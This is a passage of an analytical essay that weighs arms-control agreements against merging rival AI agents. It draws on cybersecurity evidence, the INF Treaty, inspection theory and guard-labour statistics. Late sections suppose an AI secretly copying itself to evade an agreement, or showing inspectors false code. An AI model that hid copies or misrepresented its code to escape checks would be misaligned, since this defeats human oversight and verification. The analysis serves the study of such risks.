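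Suppose two companies together spend 20 units on security, with 12 going to their machines, 6 to monitoring and 2 to guarding against each other. If they merge, they still spend 12 on their machines, but monitoring falls to 3 and they no longer guard against each other, so the total falls to 15. Only 2 of the 5 units saved come from ending mutual suspicion. The companies could have saved the other 3 without merging, by sharing one monitoring centre. The merged company might not save even the 2 units, because it might keep its internal barriers to make it harder for an intruder in one half to reach the other.

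Most companies have much more to fear from criminals and foreign states than from each other. Their situation is close to the earlier example of defences that cannot attack, in which two agents out of ten saved nothing by merging because they still had to keep out the other eight. Rival states attack each other's networks, so they may have more to gain from merging, but they would mainly save what they spend on threats that only another state could pose. The same software fix keeps out both spies and thieves, so a state that no longer feared a rival's spies would still need it.

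### Whether AI is making attacks cheaper

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the clearest recent evidence that attacks are becoming cheaper. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing. Unlike the institute's earlier test networks, it contains no deliberate weakness for AI models to find. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports how three OpenAI models performed.

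| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |

As recently as April, the AI Security Institute had found only one model that could complete an attack on a smaller, weakly defended network. That model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

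The $168 figure comes from a test, and breaking into a real company could cost a different amount. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the institute tested the models with their safeguards off and no security team watching for them. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended, as if an intruder already had a foothold. The network was smaller than most companies' networks, so it had fewer ways in but also less to search. A real attacker would have to avoid detection and might risk arrest.

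Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the challenges rated hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the highest category. Very well-protected targets may still be beyond GPT-6 Astra, at least within the limits of such tests.

The falling price matters even if many attacks fail. At $168 an attempt, an attacker could target a thousand organisations for $168,000 and might need only a few successes to profit. The ability to carry out these attacks also spreads quickly. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that models anyone can download trail the leading ones by about seven months on the institute's earlier test network, and cost a fraction as much to run.

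Defenders can buy the same models and search their own networks for roughly the same price. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says AI is helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. For example, the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month, and a government trial of AI on its own networks found hundreds of possible problems (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

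Finding a flaw is often easier than fixing it. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises an argument by Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief. He argues that an attacker's AI gets a clear signal when it succeeds, and the attacker loses little when it fails. A defender's AI works on live systems, where a bad repair can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent, so a person has to weigh each action. Meanwhile the flaw remains until someone installs the fix, a delay that Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws leaves out.

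In September 2026, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but observers had seen no comparable rise in attacks. By late November, the NCSC had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used only familiar weaknesses, and standard precautions would have prevented nearly all the incidents. Their tools were also easy to detect, though later ones may be harder to detect.

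AI therefore seems to have cut the cost of attack faster than the cost of defence so far, and careless organisations have suffered most. The NCSC still expects defenders to keep a "structural advantage", because they control and can change the systems they protect. This could be true in the long run even if Chismon is right about the next few years. Artificial agents that can test and install their own repairs within minutes might benefit from this advantage sooner than a company whose managers have to approve each repair. None of the evidence gives a value for the offensive advantage m in Fearon's model, so it cannot show how far the lowest safe burden has moved.

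### What organisations can share

Organisations can share fixes, audits and warnings about attackers without merging. When one team finds a flaw and writes a fix, everyone who uses the software can install it. Britain is also building shared national defences. It has set aside £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for flaws across the economy, and £60 million for the first phase of a network of defensive AI agents. The NCSC will supply the platform and information about threats, while security companies and volunteer developers build the agents.

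Shared protection encourages free-riding, as alliances do. Suppose an audit costs $1 million and would save each of 10,000 companies an average of $1,000. Together they would gain $10 million, but a company that would save only about $1,000 would not pay for the audit alone. A single owner of all the companies would pay for it. One large company with more than $1 million at stake would also pay, and the others would then benefit without paying.

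In *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), the economist Hal Varian examined how the harm from free-riding depends on the kind of protection. If one good effort protects everyone, as when someone finds a flaw in shared software, the work falls to whoever has most to gain relative to the cost. If protection is only as good as the weakest effort, as when an intruder can enter a network through one careless member, the others gain little by doing more than that member. A merged agent would count all the benefits in both cases, but separate agents could solve the first problem with joint funding and the second with minimum standards. The British government plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches that their insecure products cause. Such liability would also give them more reason to protect others.

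PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use, shows both the value and the weaknesses of sharing. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) announced fixes on 21 October for two critical flaws that could let an outsider run programs on other people's servers. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that AI found the problem before attackers did.

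PHP's developers had known about one of the flaws since a 2024 audit. Greig (2026) explains in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* why they had not fixed it. Each possible repair risked breaking other software or creating a new weakness, nobody knew of a way to use the flaw to take over a server, and the few people who understood the code were busy. The security team decided by consensus and could not agree. Work stopped and restarted for months until AI companies reviewed the code and raised the alarm in August 2026.

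Lack of money was part of the problem. In *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), a member of the team describes it as a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time, and asks businesses that depend on PHP to contribute. *Lack of staff and funding*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the project has one full-time staff member. PHP is behind most of the web, so even a tiny contribution from each user would have paid for many more people. But more money might not have settled the disagreement over the repair, and a single owner would have faced the same technical risks.

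The organisations involved had agreed to keep the flaws secret until everyone could release fixes together. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the flaws leaked one day before the planned release. Chainguard, a software security company, shipped fixes to its customers before the agreed date, and its chief executive said that reports of attacks justified this. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) disputes those reports. An early fix protects one company's customers but can help attackers find the flaw while everyone else is exposed. The parts of a merged agent would have no customers of their own to favour in this way.

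Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release. In *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, Arghire (2026) dates the first attack attempts to 17 October and reports mass activity shortly after the fixes came out. Many servers run outdated versions of PHP.

Sharing fixes works best between organisations that are not enemies. An agent that tells a rival about a flaw gives up the chance to use it against that rival, and states sometimes keep flaws secret for this reason. Shared fixes can therefore greatly reduce spending on defence against third parties, but they do less to reduce what two hostile agents spend against each other, which a merger would end.

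### When everything fails at once

Merged agents would have good reason to run the same software everywhere, since they could then find and fix each flaw once. But one flaw would also expose every system. Dan Geer and six other security experts made this argument about Microsoft in *CyberInsecurity* (2003). Nearly all personal computers ran its operating system, so an attack that worked on one could spread to most of the others. The experts compared this to a monoculture in farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop.

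A failure can spread the same way without an attacker. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update to a program that protects computers from intruders. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines crashed, less than 1% of the total. Airlines, hospitals and banks had to stop work, and Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

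That is about 3% of what the world spent on security in 2024, so a uniform system could survive an occasional failure of this size and still save money overall. A failure that nobody could repair would be much worse. A uniform system with a 1% chance of total failure each year has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a century. Splitting it into two halves that fail independently, each with the same 1% chance, leaves the average yearly loss unchanged but reduces the chance that both fail in the same year to about 1% over the century. If only one half failed, the other could rebuild it.

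Variety also has drawbacks. An organisation with two operating systems has to learn and repair both, and an intruder can try both but needs to break into only one. Kenneth Birman and Fred Schneider, in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), argue that uniform software can be a sensible defence if each copy varies automatically in its internal details. People then have only one system to configure correctly, and an attack that works on one copy may fail on another. Such variation would not have prevented the CrowdStrike failure, since the same faulty update reached every machine.

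Separate organisations can also suffer from monoculture, as the PHP and CrowdStrike cases show, and a merged agent could run several kinds of software. Its central control is harder to diversify. When two agents are separate, an intruder who takes over one still has to defeat the other. In a merged agent, an intruder who could issue orders in its name might gain the resources of both, whatever software each machine ran. The merged agent could require several independent parts to approve any important order, but it would then have to spend resources again on some of the duplicated guards that the merger was supposed to make unnecessary.

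## What merging costs, compared with arms limits

Arms limits and mergers both depend on agents checking one another. Under arms limits the agents stay separate, so each has to keep checking the others for as long as the agreement lasts. Agents that merge do most of their checking once, when they agree how much weight the merged agent will give to each one's goals, make sure that it will pursue this compromise, and hand over everything they own. A mistake in this process may be permanent, whereas agents can correct a flawed arms agreement later.

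### Why inspections can be dangerous

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that arms limits are rare because inspections can expose a state to attack. Someone who visits a military base to look for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. People usually explain the rarity by the fear of secret cheating, but Coe and Vaynman object that a state can prove it isn't cheating by letting inspectors in.

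An agreement therefore needs inspections that are likely enough to catch cheating to deter it, but that don't reveal so much that the inspecting side would rather use the information to attack or to arm. Suppose a state would gain 10 units by cheating unnoticed and lose 30 if caught. Inspectors then need at least a 25% chance of detecting cheating. Suppose also that an attack would leave the inspecting side 9 units worse off than peace, but that every ten percentage points of detection reveal secrets that make attacking worth 2 units more. Inspections are then safe up to a 45% chance of detection, so any level between 25% and 45% will work. If the secrets are worth 5 units instead of 2, inspections become dangerous above 18%, which is below the 25% needed to deter cheating, so no agreement is possible.

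In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is always possible if inspections reveal nothing useful to an attacker, even if one state could quickly build a decisive weapon. With perfect inspections, the rival sees any cheating at once and responds as fast as it would to open arming without a deal, so signing leaves the rival no worse off. They also show in an appendix that their main results hold when both sides can arm.

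In the earlier example, states could not safely cut their burden below 3.8%, assuming an attacker can arm for a full period before its rival responds. If inspections halved the force an attacker could build in that time, the lowest safe burden would fall to 1.8%, and halving the force again would lower it to 0.9%. Better inspections therefore leave less for a merger to save.

### The treaty on intermediate-range missiles

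The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how states can get around the problem. It eliminated all American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range. Satellites could count missiles in fixed silos, but these smaller missiles were on mobile launchers that could move at night, so each side needed inspectors on the ground.

The first negotiations, in 1980–83, failed. The United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, and the Soviet Union refused because it thought inspectors would learn the strengths and weaknesses of its other weapons. American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, since Soviet inspectors would have seen American radar, stealth technology and industrial processes.

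When talks resumed in 1985, American negotiators looked for inspections that would reveal less. They proposed intrusive inspections at only one production site, with a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the factory was the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded that their military was resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Both sides knew that the inspections might miss some violations, but judged that they would catch enough.

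The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had provided. The United States later accused Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, writes that any new agreement faces much the same technical challenge of proving compliance without becoming more vulnerable to spies.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three cases: the superpowers' rivalry in the Cold War, the arms competition between the world wars, and Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War. Together, these account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. This is good evidence that the problem is common, though Coe and Vaynman did not choose the cases at random.

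### Whether monitoring outpaces hiding

Sometimes monitoring has improved faster than hiding. An American proposal to freeze the number of nuclear weapons failed in 1964, but a similar negotiation succeeded in 1972, after satellites made missile silos easy to count. Mobile missiles then made hiding easier again, until INF Treaty negotiators found a way to inspect them. Coe and Vaynman conjecture that satellite pictures and electronic eavesdropping made arms agreements more common in the later twentieth century.

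How well arms limits can be verified depends largely on the size of what an agent has to hide. Warships take years to build and look nothing like civilian vessels, but a cyberweapon can sit on an ordinary computer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers only large projects, those that use thousands of AI chips for months. That would no longer be enough if better methods let a rival do the same dangerous work with a few hundred chips, because inspectors would have to search far more buildings.

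Designers can also keep secrets away from the places inspectors need to visit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres apart from other data centres and from sensitive military sites. It also suggests that AI systems might one day inspect secret material and report only whether it complies.

A neutral inspector of this kind would in principle remove the trade-off, but both sides have to trust it. American intelligence reportedly placed agents in the United Nations teams that inspected Iraq. Saddam Hussein's security office was responsible for both hiding weapons programmes and protecting him, so an inspector who investigated the weapons would also have learned how to overthrow him. Iraq obstructed inspections even after it suspended its programmes, and the United States took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was still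 hiding weapons.

### Agreeing on the weights

Before agents merge, they have to decide how much each one's goals will count. Using a weighted average, as in the original merging proposal, can lead the merged agent to ignore one side's goals entirely. Suppose it has 100 units of resources, each of which can make one paperclip or one thumbtack, and it gives paperclips a weight of 0.6 and thumbtacks 0.4. Making 100 paperclips scores 60, while making 60 paperclips and 40 thumbtacks scores only 52, so the agent would make no thumbtacks.

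The agents could write a 60–40 division of resources into the new agent's goals. They could also hold a lottery with a 60% chance that the new agent makes only paperclips and a 40% chance that it makes only thumbtacks. On average, each agent would get as much as under the division, but the loser would get nothing, so both would have to commit to the result before the draw.

Different beliefs complicate the bargain further. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, has shown that two parties with different beliefs can do better if their joint machine gives more priority over time to the one whose predictions turn out right. Suppose they start with equal weights, and one thinks an event is 80% likely while the other thinks it is 20% likely. If the event happens, the first party's goals get 80% of the weight. Both would accept this in advance because each expects to be right.

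### Whether a new agent is easier to check

Dai argued that a newly built AI would be much easier to verify than an existing one. An existing AI could show inspectors one program and run another. Two agents that build a third together can agree on the design, assemble it on computers they both control, and watch it from the start.

This is a real advantage, but agents that know which program is running may still not know what it will do. Developers train today's AI systems on large amounts of data rather than writing out their goals line by line. Two agents could watch every step of the training and still be unsure what the resulting system would do in a new situation.

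Critics of the merging proposal doubt that AIs will have goals that anyone can separate from the rest of the system. Combining the goals of two neural networks might then be as hard as combining those of two people. One reply is that the agents could merge without an exact formula, by finding the parts of each network that judge outcomes and training a successor on a weighted average of those judgements. Another is that AIs with separable goals would merge, gain the benefits of cooperation and out-compete the others. The second reply is weaker, because separable goals might make an AI less capable, and an agent that benefits from others' cooperation without contributing may do better than those that cooperate.

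A second objection is that an AI can choose which code to show. An AI that always revealed its true code could also be at a disadvantage against one that didn't. Building a new agent in a place that both sides watch avoids much of this problem, because neither has to trust the other's existing code. But each side still has to check that the other has handed over everything it owns, which means inspecting the old agents. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, since a few hidden weapons matter more when the other side has none. A merger is like a limit of zero on everything the original agents own, so it would also need more monitoring than a partial limit.

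AIs might also break agreements more easily than people do because they can copy themselves. A person who cheats has only one body for the police to find, but an AI could hide a copy on a distant computer and let the original shut down. Suppose two agents merge into one with 200 units a year, which it divides equally between their goals, and one of them secretly keeps a copy with 2 units a year. Even if the copy attacks and fails, the merged agent still spends 100 units a year on the copy's goals. If the offensive advantage is 0.1, the merged agent needs to spend about 10 units, or 5% of its resources, on guards to make an attack unattractive.

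The agents could reduce this cost with a rule that the merged agent stops serving the goals of any original that attacks it. An attack would then put the copy's 100 units at risk, so 0.2 units of guards would be enough. But the rule would give each original a reason to stage an attack and blame the other. Secure storage is another partial solution. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests keeping an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in a few monitored places where even its developer could not secretly copy them. Agents could also transfer their resources gradually, so that neither could gain much by stopping at any one step.

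Dai's argument also implies that merging is less valuable, because two agents that could build a successor they both trust could probably also build an inspector they both trust. The inspector would need a much simpler goal than a successor, since it would only have to look at everything and report whether each side was keeping to the limits. If the agents could reliably build one, they could keep far fewer arms without merging. But the inspector could not stop a breakout, so they would still need enough arms to respond to its warning.

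### Arming to get better terms

If an agent's weight in the merged agent depends on its power, the prospect of a merger gives each side a reason to arm. Suppose each agent's weight will equal its share of their total arms, and both expect to benefit from the merged agent for the equivalent of a hundred years. A larger share would then be worth so much that each would put everything it had into arms until they signed the merger agreement.

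The standard reply is that agents can take account of power they haven't built when they bargain. They can estimate who would win an arms race and what resources it would use, then set the weights accordingly and keep those resources. An agent might get extra weight because it could build a weapon that would destroy half of what the other agent values, even if it never builds it. Coe and Vaynman make the same point about states, which could in principle negotiate the settlement that arming would eventually produce.

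Merging works best when both sides know what each could build. An agent with a secret advantage may be unable to prove it without revealing the secret. Its rival could promise in advance to accept a smaller weight for its own goals if a check confirmed the advantage, and they could build that promise into the new agent. But even claiming to have a secret gives a rival some information, and a weak agent may bluff. An agent that is growing quickly also has a reason to prolong the talks.

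Counting unbuilt weapons may also reward threats. An agent with no other use for a weapon might develop the ability to build it just to demand better terms. The two agents could instead base their weights on what each owned before the talks began. This removes the reward for arming during the talks, but an agent that would do much better in a war might refuse those terms. No general theory offers an agreed way to distinguish fair bargaining from extortion.

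### What a merged agent keeps paying

A merged agent no longer faces its former rival, but it may still have to keep its parts working toward the same goals. Parts that run in different places learn different things, and their goals may diverge. The agent could regularly compare each part with a protected record of the agreed goals and repair any part that had changed. These checks would take computing power and communication, and the agent would also have to guard the record.

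Human societies put a lot of work into this kind of enforcement. In *Guard Labor*, Bowles and Jayadev (2004) counted American workers whose main task is to enforce rules and property claims rather than produce things. The count included supervisors, police, private guards, prison staff, soldiers and people who make military equipment. They also counted prisoners and the unemployed, because in their model the threat of prison or dismissal makes other people comply.

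By this measure, guard labour came to about 26% of the American labour force in 2002. Supervisors made up 15.7%, the unemployed 4.8% and the military 1.5%. Since 1966, the military's share had fallen from 5.4%, but the total had risen from about 21%. A country can therefore devote much less of its labour to outside enemies without devoting less to enforcement overall. According to the Santa Fe Institute, a 2014 update by Bowles and Jayadev found that guard labour's share of the American labour force had risen fivefold since 1890.

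The total depends heavily on what counts as enforcement. Many supervisors also solve technical problems, and some of the unemployed are between jobs. The economist Martin Hart-Landsberg left out the unemployed and supervisors of ordinary workers, and counted 5.2 million Americans in protective services, the military and weapons production in 2011, a little over 3% of the labour force.

Guard labour also varies between countries, from about a tenth of the labour force in Switzerland to over a fifth in Britain and the United States, by Bowles and Jayadev's estimates. These figures leave out police and private guards, for which they lacked comparable data. More unequal countries had more guard labour, which suggests that the amount of enforcement a union needs depends on whether its members accept the terms. But the correlation doesn't prove that inequality causes guard labour, and informal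 pressure from neighbours and colleagues may replace some paid enforcement in countries with less guard labour.

These figures are evidence that an agent with no rivals can still need enforcement. They do not measure how much a merger would add to the cost of enforcement, because two countries that united would already employ supervisors and police and might need no more of them afterwards. The comparison between Switzerland and the United States also suggests that the cost of enforcement can vary by more than the entire cost of armed peace.

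Better monitoring can reduce this cost. In the 1980s, American trucking companies installed recorders that showed how fast their drivers had driven and how long they had stopped. Bowles and Jayadev report that drivers slowed down and that independent drivers who owned their trucks lost much of their market. The independent drivers had held an advantage because they paid for their own fuel and so had a strong reason to save it. Cheaper monitoring therefore made it easier for one company to own many trucks. For AI agents, it could similarly reduce the cost of both arms limits and mergers.

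An AI whose parts all shared the same goals might need very little internal policing. Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton must have the faults of large human bureaucracies. A superintelligent machine acting as a singleton might do little more than guarantee security, and those living under it might hardly notice it. But keeping internal policing low would depend on getting the machine's goals right at the start, so more checks before the merger could reduce the policing needed afterwards.

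A merged agent would have no outside rivals to correct its mistakes. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might keep different societies within it, so that some could serve as examples if others failed. But technology that prevented any internal challenge could make a singleton, and therefore its mistakes, permanent. Keeping the societies independent enough to correct mistakes could also bring back some of the rivalry that the merger had ended.

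### When merging pays

The comparison comes down to a short formula. Let b be the burden under the best available arms limits, e the part that the merged agent still needs against outsiders, and g its standing cost of internal policing and administration. All three are shares of resources per period, so merging saves b − e − g in every period. A saving of 1 unit per period is worth 1/(1 − δ) units in total, where δ is the discount factor. Merging pays if

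(b − e − g) / (1 − δ) > K,

where K is the one-off cost of merging, measured in periods' worth of resources.

If the burden is 3.8%, as in the earlier model, and e is 0.5%, g is 1% and δ is 0.99, the agents save 2.3% of their resources per period, which is worth 2.3 periods' resources in total. The table changes one condition at a time. The numbers are only illustrations, except for the 3.8% and the figures derived from the same model.

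| Condition | Saving per period | Total value, in periods' resources |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 2.3% | 2.3 |
| No arms limits (b = 10%) | 8.5% | 8.5 |
| Inspections halve an attacker's head start (b = 1.8%) | 0.3% | 0.3 |
| Defence against outsiders doubles (e = 1%) | 1.8% | 1.8 |
| Standing cost doubles (g = 2%) | 1.3% | 1.3 |
| Standing cost rises to 4% | −0.7% | −0.7 |
| Less patient agents (δ = 0.95) | 2.3% | 0.5 |
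| More patient agents (δ = 0.999) | 2.3% | 23 |

Patience affects how much a merger is worth, but it cannot turn a loss into a gain. If g is 4%, the agents lose by merging at any discount factor, and the more they care about the future, the more they lose. With b and e as in the base case, they can gain by merging only if g is below 3.3%. The second and third rows show how inspections affect the value of a merger. If fear of spying rules out any arms limits, a merger is worth more than three times as much as in the base case, and if inspections work very well, it is worth almost nothing.

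The one-off cost of merging could easily exceed 2.3 periods' resources. If a period is a year, three years of all-out arming before the merger would be enough. A small chance of a permanent mistake would be enough too. With δ at 0.99, an agent's whole future is worth about a hundred periods' resources, so a 1% chance that the new agent will pursue something worthless to both original agents is an expected loss of about one period's resources. A 2.3% chance cancels the entire saving from merging. Even if there were no arms limits, a chance of just under 9% would cancel it.

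Risks that recur every year matter even more. A 0.1% yearly chance of losing everything is about as bad for a patient agent as giving up 9% of its income. If armed peace carries such a risk and a merged agent does not, avoiding it is a stronger reason to merge than any saving on arms. The same arithmetic counts against merging if the merged agent is more likely to collapse or break up.

Agents that are otherwise safe under arms limits therefore lose little by being careful. In the base case, they lose 2.3% of one year's resources by waiting a year. The delay is worthwhile if it lets them reduce the chance of a permanent mistake by more than about 0.02 percentage points.
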